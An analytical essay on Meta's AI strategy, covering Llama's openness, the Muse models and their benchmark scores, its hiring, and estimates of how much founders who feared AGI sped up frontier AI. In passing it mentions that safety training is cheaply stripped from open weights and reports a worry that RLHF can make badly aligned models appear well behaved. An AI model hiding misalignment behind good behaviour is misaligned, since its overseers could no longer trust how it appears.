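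The benefit of safety research is the hardest part of the comparison to measure. Papers that use Llama would be easy to count, but nobody knows how many of them made a later model safer. There is also no agreed way to weigh that benefit against how cheaply people can remove Llama's safeguards. The net effect of the risk-motivated labs' safety research is also hard to measure, since RLHF came partly from alignment research and also made ChatGPT possible.

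On the evidence, OpenAI did by far the most to improve the best models and attract money to AI. Llama probably did more than any of the risk-motivated labs to make model weights widely available in 2023 and 2024, and to help outside researchers after OpenAI stopped publishing. Llama's effect faded once Chinese developers released better open models.

### Why does Meta now keep its best models closed?

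Meta has since become less open itself. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights, to the dismay of developers who had built on Llama. *Life After Llama*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, called the change "a significant loss for the developer community". Meta has released some weights since then, but not those of its best model:

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed: free in Meta's apps, with software access for selected partners |
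| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed: software access, and a stronger version for subscribers to Meta's coding tool |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, Meta's own licence with limits on commercial use |

Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a single consumer GPU (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), and Meta says two Mac Studio desktop computers can run it (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen treats the release as a change of direction (*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026), but Meta opened the model three days after it started selling the better Muse Wonder.

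Meta probably slowed the spread of AI a little by keeping Muse Spark closed in April. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that month, scored 151.6. Epoch AI equates 8 points with about four months of progress, so an open release would have advanced open models by about two months. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the true gain could be zero.

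Safety is a possible reason, and Zuckerberg hinted at it in 2025. Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark included monitoring users for repeated dangerous requests, which Meta can't do when the model runs on other people's computers.

But this explanation fits the October release badly. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in its framework. Outsiders have stripped out safety training cheaply before, and Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report was ready. Perhaps Meta found in testing that the new training was harder to remove, or that the model knew too little to be dangerous without it. If not, a company that had kept Muse Spark closed for safety would have had good reason to keep version 1.2 closed too.

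Business reasons explain the sequence better. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that Meta could release its models openly because it did not make its money by selling access to them. By 2026 it was selling access through its developer service and coding subscription, and giving away its best model would have undercut both. Releasing a small model or its previous large one loses it few sales. It also gives developers an American alternative to Qwen, and the licence means some commercial users of Muse Spark Open still pay.

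When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it would not say whether it would ever release the weights. "We're still committed to open source," Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. If Meta is withholding the weights mainly for business reasons, it should release them once it has something better to sell. If it still doesn't, safety becomes the more likely explanation.

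## Did money, hiring and computing power bring Meta to the frontier?

On 30 June 2025, twelve weeks after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wanted a small new group to start on models that would reach the frontier "in the next year or so" (memo text in Siegler, *Zuck's Eleven*). *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) described the plan as a wager that "unlimited capital, top talent, and raw computing power" would win. If those three inputs are enough to build frontier AI, Meta should have caught up, since few companies could afford more of them.

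### What Meta spent

The largest payment was $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a deal that brought Wang to Meta as its first chief AI officer. Wang is not a computer scientist, and Goldman thought Meta's researchers might resent having him in charge. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research.

Accounts of the pay offers differ. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who had heard from several people Zuckerberg tried to recruit, told Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* that the offers started at $2 million a year. He later wrote that Zuckerberg was negotiating more than $10 million a year in cash with people at big AI labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article about one of the recruits, Meta's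 spokesman Andy Stone said that only a few leadership posts came with total pay of about that size. Das's figures were second-hand and Altman was trying to keep his staff, so Stone's version may be nearer the truth. Palazzolo and Huang estimated in *What Zuckerberg’s New AI Team is Good At* that the first 14 researchers would cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

Spending on researchers is small next to the cost of chips and buildings. Meta reported capital spending of about $39 billion for 2024 and $72 billion for 2025, and even a billion dollars for researchers would have been under 2% of the 2025 figure. For 2026 it planned up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than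 $600 billion in the United States. These totals include machines that rank posts and place adverts as well as those that train language models. The spending includes the Prometheus data centre, and Meta is also investing in another large site, Hyperion.

### Where the researchers came from

Zuckerberg's memo named 11 new researchers and engineers. Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice AI. *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) names three more who had left OpenAI's Zurich office together a week earlier. *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (Reuters, 2025) adds Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's team for large AI models.

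| Previous employer | In the memo | Reported separately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sesame | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 17 |

So 15 of these 17 came directly from one of the three risk-motivated labs. The count excludes executives and covers only people whose names were public by early July 2025, who were probably better known than the rest. An unverified leaked list of 44 staff, which Das posted that month, showed a lower but still high share, with 40% from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale (Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*).

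The recruits had worked on things Meta lacked, such as reasoning models. According to the memo, Trapit Bansal had pioneered reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning at OpenAI. Hongyu Ren, Wei and Shengjia Zhao had also worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Zhao, the division's chief scientist, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well. Jack Rae had led DeepMind's work on Gopher and Chinchilla, whose results the LLaMA team had started from.

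Money did not get Meta everyone it wanted. Meta tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, though it hired that company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, according to The Decoder. Das said that several researchers had turned Zuckerberg down in favour of jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" (Jones, 2025, *Meta’s new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*), and claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had taken an offer. But OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the losses to a break-in at home, which suggests that OpenAI had lost more than its weaker staff.

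Some recruits did not stay long. Pang had left by August 2026. That month Jiahui Yu, who had helped set up TBD Lab and led its image and video work, announced that he was leaving to start a company. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off his departure until the Muse launch. In the same weeks Meta hired Luke Metz from OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). High pay seems to have been enough to assemble a team for one generation of models, but Meta has had to keep recruiting.

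### What this does to the test

Meta had far more money and computing power than DeepSeek, yet Llama 4 disappointed and Meta fell behind DeepSeek. So money and computing power were not enough without the right people, and Meta hired most of its new senior staff from labs whose founders had worried about AGI.

Industry insiders told Goldman in 2025 that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build the most advanced language models. People could learn much of the craft only by working on such a model, and OpenAI was the best place to do that in 2023 and 2024. Meta's success would therefore show that a rich company can buy its way close to a frontier that others have already reached. It would be much weaker evidence that a company could get there first with money alone.

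However, some of these people already had experience when they joined OpenAI. Siegler noted that five of the 11 had worked at Google at some point. Wei had spent more than two years there and Huiwen Chang more than four before they joined OpenAI in 2023, and Shuchao Bi had spent over ten years at YouTube and Google. Google was doing serious work on language models before it bought DeepMind, so without OpenAI some of these people would probably have learned similar skills there, perhaps more slowly. There is also no evidence that the recruits themselves were worried about AGI. Meta hired them for their experience, which an engineer can gain at a lab without sharing its founders' fears.

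Wang also complicates the test because he had published his concern about superintelligence, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, three months before he arrived to take charge. His company had also worked with the Center for AI Safety on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models. In the memo, Zuckerberg praised Wang as the most impressive founder of his generation, which suggests he hired Wang for his business record. Still, from June 2025 it is hard to describe Meta's AI work as run entirely by sceptics.

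### How good were the Muse models?

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about nine months after the memo. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says that it rebuilt its pretraining methods and then trained a series of small models to fit a scaling law. From this it estimated that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick had needed for the same performance. If that holds at full size, better methods helped Meta as much as ten times the computing power would have. However, the estimate comes from small models, and the old recipe was a weak baseline.

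Meta also trained Muse Spark to reason, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised long thinking. At first the model improved by thinking for longer. Then the penalty took effect, and the model learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens before lengthening its reasoning again to get harder ones right. Using fewer tokens matters to a company that wants to offer a reasoning model free to billions of people. Meta admitted that Muse Spark still had gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

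Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not say how the model compared with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it trailed their flagships on one coding leaderboard. By September the gap looked small. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index, ranked Muse Spark 1.3 third, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). That version was available only to some of Meta's partners.

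On 12 October Meta made its strongest claims, for Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. "These are true frontier models," Wang told Fried, and Meta published benchmarks on which they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried ended the article by asking whether those results would hold up in independent testing.

At first it did. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gives Muse Wonder Full 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, and Meta dropped out of the top group. The table gives scores on the new version of the index:

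| Model | Developer | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58, later 59 | October, November |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | October |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | November |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | November |

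The scores come from four pages by Artificial Analysis: the October announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Wonder Full is missing from the table because none of these pages gives its overall score. Its score in October was at most 50, because Gemini 4 Argon ranked sixth with 50 and the five models above it all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Muse Wonder Full led one of the index's nine tests, GDP.pdf, which measures professional work and counts for 5% of the index.

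Meta's fall could mean that its models had been too closely fitted to well-known tests. The new version draws more of its score, 60%, from tests that keep their questions or answers secret. Meta's launch post, however, had said that Muse Wonder Full was unusually good at unfamiliar tasks. The revision also changed which skills count. A quarter of the score now comes from science, and Artificial Analysis dropped a test of professional work, the area Meta had emphasised. Other models' positions changed too, with the best open model going from three points behind the leader to 12.

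Cost also weakens the claim of parity. At its highest effort setting, Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. Meta does better with small models. Muse Ember, released in November, was the cheapest model to score 36 or more, at 14 cents per task, about a third of what Claude Haiku 5.5 cost for the same score. Meta gives an assistant to billions of people, so it may care more about low cost than about first place.

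Meta was clearly much closer to the frontier at the end of 2026 than it had been with Llama 4, and for a few weeks that autumn it was arguably there. It fell behind when its rivals released their next models, and by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the four highest scores.

### FAIR's decline and LeCun's exit

FAIR gained little from the rebuilding. The memo placed it inside the new division but did not mention LeCun, as Siegler noticed. Meta cut about 600 jobs in October 2025, including those of some of FAIR's senior directors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025). On 18 November LeCun confirmed that he was leaving.

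LeCun said he was leaving to continue the research on advanced machine intelligence that he had been pursuing at FAIR and NYU. At a conference in December, he said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative models and that this kind of research had to happen elsewhere, in Paris (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). The dispute over publication rules and his reporting to Wang probably also played a part, and SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report that he had clashed with colleagues. But his scientific disagreement with Meta was real and long-standing, and Meta was spending more and more on language models.

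LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is developing world models. He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the French health technology company Nabla. Nabla will get first access to AMI's models for use in health care. Meta did not invest in AMI but planned a partnership with it.

LeCun sought €500 million for AMI and raised about twice as much. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that AMI had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. This was a very large sum for a company less than three months old, but only about 7% of what Meta paid for its share of Scale. The investment shows that a well-known sceptic of AI doom can raise money for an ambitious lab, but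 it isn't evidence that world models will work.

### Did Meta have to abandon FAIR's approach?

The timing suggests they did. FAIR let academics choose their own problems and publish the results, and its chief scientist doubted language models. Meta came close to the frontier only after it had hired outsiders, concentrated them on one series of language models, shrunk FAIR and stopped releasing the weights of its best models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model "a clean break" from Llama.

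But Al-Dahle's product group, not FAIR, built Llama 4 and every other Llama since the second. Goldman reported that Meta had increasingly sidelined FAIR in the models' development. So the way of working that Meta abandoned in 2025 was mainly the product group's. The best precedent for the new team is arguably FAIR's small Paris group, which built the first LLaMA. In his memo, Zuckerberg likewise asked for a "small talent-dense effort", though with vastly more computing power and much less freedom to publish.

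FAIR had also already lost that kind of talent, since most of the Paris group left before Zuckerberg started offering recruits such high pay. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Goldman that the company had no leaders who were good at connecting research with products. In his view, FAIR could have kept its academic habits if somebody had quickly turned its best results into models, as OpenAI and DeepMind did.

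Meta might have done much of its catching up without the new recruits. DeepSeek had published a working method for training reasoning models in January 2025, which Meta's existing staff could read, and they would also have had Prometheus. Meta has disclosed too little about how it built Muse for outsiders to separate the effects of the new people, the new machines and other labs' papers. But Meta cut its pretraining compute tenfold in the nine months after the new team arrived, which suggests better methods. The hiring is therefore the most likely cause of the catch-up, though Meta also needed the computing power to turn those methods into a large model. LeCun's research on world models played no visible part.

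## Does Meta's record show that frontier AI did not need founders who feared it?

Meta's record is good evidence that a company can build a large AI lab, and eventually come close to the frontier, under leaders who don't fear AGI. It is weaker evidence about when frontier models would have arrived if nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who claims that frontier AI needed the founders of those labs could mean that, without them, there would have been:

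1. no large deep learning labs
2. no frontier models
3. frontier models, but later
4. frontier models with different safety norms, meaning different expectations about how developers test, release and talk about AI

### Would there have been labs and models at all?

Large deep learning labs would almost certainly have existed without founders who feared AI. Facebook opened one mainly because neural networks had started to work and Google was hiring the people who understood them. The worried founders did something rarer when they started companies that openly aimed at AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman saying it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", when he was looking for partners for what became OpenAI. He said people were afraid to talk to him.

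In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind to get funding. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, as Alton quotes in *The end is nigh*. Altman may have been teasing, because Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's founding as a disaster for humanity. Altman is a good witness to his own reasons for starting the company, but he can't know what other people would have done if he hadn't started it.

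Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress before OpenAI began. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, so that introduction could have contributed to the founding of OpenAI and, through its former staff, Anthropic. But Musk had his own reasons for wanting a rival to Google.

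Few people in this debate think that frontier models would never have arrived without founders who feared AI. The transformer came out of ordinary language research at Google, and the GPT method of pretraining, which Alec Radford introduced at OpenAI, had nothing to do with alignment. Meta's leaders dismissed extinction risk throughout the Llama years, and Meta still built a model near the frontier, although it borrowed much of the method from labs whose founders did worry about that risk. Google Brain, DeepSeek and Mistral also built leading or nearly leading models without founders known for fearing AGI, though DeepSeek and Mistral also started from others' methods.

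### How much earlier did frontier models arrive?

Most of the real disagreement is about timing. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka gave no figure for the speed-up, but he thought it happened because research on RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, which brought in investment and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He also thought that talking about the dangers of AGI had mostly made people more excited about building it.

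A reader asked him in the comments whether he meant a speed-up of six to 48 months or more than a decade. The writer who answered thought a decade on average would be "quite extreme" and gave about a 3% chance to a speed-up of more than ten years. Someone else guessed five years. A third person had assumed people meant ten to forty years, and would not have given up all of LessWrong's writing on alignment to get five years back.

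The reader who asked the question also argued that an early start might not bring AGI forward by much. Founders with a vision of AGI made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models. Without them, companies would have started later, but demand from video games and other industries would have kept improving chips. A late starter could then train much larger models for the same money and pass quickly through stages that had taken the early labs years. Even if the worried founders had given the field a ten-year head start, which the reader doubted, the reader expected that AGI would arrive less than four years later without them.

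Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, blamed the community worried about AI for speeding it up before ChatGPT existed, so his opinion didn't come from hindsight about the boom of 2023. In a July 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger reported Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' fears about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. He didn't say that Nielsen was right, but he complained that effective altruists had not grappled with the possibility. The claim can't be quite right about DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, before effective altruism had a name, though it fits better if applied to Yudkowsky's circle.

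In 2025 the AI policy researcher David Manheim wrote a fictional history, a "quiet AGI timeline", of a world with no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic and no famous person warning about AI. He pointed out that a story is not evidence. In it, transformers still come out of research on machine translation, and cloud companies sell crude language models as a minor service. Nobody tries to make the models much bigger, because nobody is aiming at general intelligence. Models of GPT-4's size arrive in 2026, about three years late, but by then better chips have cut the cost of training one from a hundred million dollars or more to a few million. Progress then speeds up, and by 2028 the fictional world has mostly caught up with what forecasters in the real world expect.

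One commenter thought the difference would have been smaller, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The commenter argued that technical people already had the idea of thinking machines from Deep Blue's victory at chess, the Turing test and Ray Kurzweil's long-standing predictions that computers would overtake people. The commenter also thought others would have introduced founders to investors if Yudkowsky had not. Manheim replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, and asked whether language models would have been the focus if Microsoft and Facebook had led the field.

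Facebook's and Microsoft's histories point to different answers. Facebook did not try to match GPT-3 for more than a year after it came out, but Microsoft was training very large language models before GPT-3 existed. Even so, Microsoft's work wasn't fully independent of the founders who feared AI, because the company had invested in OpenAI in 2019.

Christiano, who did some of the original work on RLHF, guessed in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by only a few tenths of a percent, or "a few days". He argued that other people would have developed RLHF as language models became more useful, and that training a model on examples of good answers works nearly as well. Like the reader who wrote to Habryka, he also thought that holding back progress would make it faster and more abrupt later.

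Habryka disagreed with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and that its effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano thought the effect came mostly from putting a chatbot on a free and simple website. Their views proved closer than they had seemed once Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that money aimed directly at AGI should count for perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate to three to ten weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

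Llama 2 partly supports each man's view. Training on examples of good answers made it usable, but Meta needed several rounds of RLHF to make it competitive with ChatGPT.

| Who made the guess | What sped AI up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| A commenter in 2023 | About nine months of competition from Anthropic | Three to five months |
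| A commenter on Manheim's story | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement for them | Six months to a year, by 2025 |
| Manheim, in fiction | The three labs and the people who warned about AGI | About three years for a model of GPT-4's size, but little by 2028 |
| A commenter on Habryka's post | People around the rationality community | About five years |

These guesses are about different things, so a person could believe several at once. Christiano's concern one person's work and one product, while the largest concern a whole movement. None comes from data. Christiano also warned against giving every famous event a large effect, because the effects would add up to more than the variation to be explained. He tends to think that fundamentals such as cheaper chips decide when a technology arrives, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular decisions. Facebook's inaction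 after GPT-3 suggests that decisions matter a great deal within one company, but the number of other companies building large models suggests that they matter less for the field as a whole.

### Fear of AGI and belief in it

The founders of the risk-motivated labs feared AGI, but they also believed that people could build it fairly soon, and OpenAI's leaders came to believe that making neural networks bigger would achieve it. FAIR's leaders lacked both the fear and the belief in scaling. So when FAIR falls behind, we can't tell from its lag alone whether the lack of fear or the lack of belief in scaling was responsible.

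| | Believed AGI was close enough to aim for | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feared it | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | No large lab |
| Did not fear it | Meta's product group, 2024 to mid-2025 | FAIR, until at least 2022 |

The empty cell is unsurprising, because someone who fears AGI but expects it to take several centuries has little reason to start a lab now. This is why fear of AGI and the belief that it is near are so hard to separate among founders.

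Belief in scaling explains the decision to build GPT-3 better than fear of AGI does. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 essay by henryaj, quotes Karen Hao's account of the decision. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single language model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. They worked for the same worried founders as Amodei, so fear of AGI did not settle the question. His plan went ahead because he believed in scaling and other leaders backed him. Facebook had plenty of the same chips but spread them over thousands of small experiments.

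Meta's leaders later came to share some of the belief in AGI without the fear of it, and the company came close to the frontier about six months after Zuckerberg made general intelligence its aim. So a company's leaders don't need to fear AGI to pursue it effectively. But Zuckerberg changed his aims only after ChatGPT, which came from a lab whose founders were worried about AGI, convinced him of what a large language model could do.

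It is harder to know whether enough people would have believed in AGI before there was such evidence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were among the few who took it seriously in public, and they also warned about it. But the belief also spread without the warnings. Legg has said that Kurzweil's optimistic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* shaped his expectations about AGI in about 2001, years before he co-founded DeepMind. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and came to fear it later.

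Fear may still have mattered because it gave people who already believed in AGI a reason to start something new. Musk backed OpenAI because he did not want Google to control AGI, and he helped recruit Sutskever from Google. Without that fear, Sutskever would probably have stayed there. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the strongest criticism of safety-motivated people concerned their part in training language models, not RLHF. If so, much depends on whether Google would have trained a model like GPT-3 with the same people and how long it would have kept the result to itself, and we can't learn either from Facebook's history.

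### A crude estimate from Meta's delays

Meta's lag does allow a rough estimate of how long a company without worried founders might have taken. There are two good pairs of models to compare:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 |
| Meta's model | OPT-175B, 3 May 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 |
| Gap | 23 months | 16 months |

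Taken literally, this means frontier models would have arrived about a year and a half to two years later. But that gap is for a lab that had others to follow, and the delay could have been different without them.

The gap could understate how long Meta would have needed on its own, because Meta was copying OpenAI. Its researchers knew before they spent anything that a model with 175 billion parameters would work, roughly how to train it, and what it should score on standard tests, all of which OpenAI had to find out. Without GPT-3, Meta might have spent a year on smaller experiments before anyone asked for a thousand chips, or it might not have tried at all.

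The gap could also be too long, because a company has less reason to hurry once another company has been first. Meta began its main run for OPT-175B more than 17 months after GPT-3 came out. If preparation took about three months, Meta spent about 14 months on other things. It might have started sooner if it could have been first and had known what being first was worth.

Both corrections can be put into one sum:

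delay = gap + time saved by copying − time lost through lack of urgency

Suppose that copying saved Meta 12 months, and that a more eager Meta would have started 10 months sooner. These two numbers are only for illustration:

| Correction applied | Sum | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23 | 23 months |
| Copying only | 23 + 12 | 35 months |
| Urgency only | 23 − 10 | 13 months |
| Both | 23 + 12 − 10 | 25 months |

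So reasonable assumptions can turn the same 23 months into a delay of one to three years. The second pair has this problem and others. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next several months testing it, so its real lead was longer than the gap between the release dates. But Llama 3.1 405B was better than the original GPT-4, so Meta had probably reached GPT-4's level somewhat before July 2024.

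Without founders who feared AI, the delay to frontier AI would have depended on the fastest remaining company, which was not Meta. In May 2021, a year after GPT-3, Naver announced a larger language model, though it too had OpenAI's results to follow.

The trend before GPT-3 gives another estimate. Nvidia's model with 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's with 17 billion came out about six months apart, so the largest models outside the three labs were doubling in size about every six months. At that rate, growing from 17 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion would have taken about 3.4 doublings, or 20 months. A model of that size would then have come out in about October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Nvidia's was an enlarged copy of GPT-2, so OpenAI had influenced this trend as well.

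A delay of one to two years for a model like GPT-3 seems the most reasonable guess, though three years is possible. The delay might have shrunk afterwards, as the reader of Habryka's post and Manheim both expected, because a late starter would have had better chips. Meta's gap did shrink, from 23 months to 16, but Meta also learned from the leaders' publications and later hired their staff, which would have been impossible without those leaders.

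### Would safety norms have been different?

Meta's record supports the claim about safety norms most strongly. The company tested its models for ordinary harms, which its reputation and customers gave it reason to do, but it followed the risk-motivated labs in publishing a policy on catastrophic risks.

This resembles Manheim's imaginary world, where companies treat guardrails as the customer's problem. When an automated agent does damage, they add monitoring dashboards and carry on. They eventually train models on human preferences, but they do it to reduce complaints. By the time somebody asks what would happen if the systems became much more capable, it is probably too late. The reader who questioned Habryka similarly thought that a few years of lost time might have been worth it, because several leading labs now at least claim to take the problem seriously.

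Another commenter, in a separate discussion, doubted that the worried founders had made so much difference. The commenter argued that eminent researchers started to worry when AI's abilities impressed them, and would have done so whoever had built the systems. Hinton and Bengio spoke out strongly only in 2023, after the new chatbots had surprised them. Marginal Revolution similarly argues that there is no real interest in safety without progress. However, other people had already spent twenty years working out the arguments by the time Hinton and Bengio became worried, and LeCun saw the same chatbots and was not persuaded.

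The new norms may also have done harm. Habryka feared that RLHF would make badly aligned systems look well behaved while they were still weak, and that people would therefore take the problem less seriously. He said that Anthropic's plan depended on its leaders being more careful than their rivals, and that if they could not be trusted, the company was just one more competitor in an arms race. The labs later retreated from their promises to pause, which gives his worry some support. Cowen expected that talk of doom would mainly put national security officials in charge of AI, and doubted that the people giving the warnings would like the result.

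The effects of fearing AGI and believing in it are easier to separate in Meta's safety planning than in the question of timing. When Meta published its first framework, in February 2025, Zuckerberg had been aiming for general intelligence for a year, so he believed in it, though he did not fear it. The framework left out loss of control, so believing in AGI was not enough to make Meta plan for that risk.
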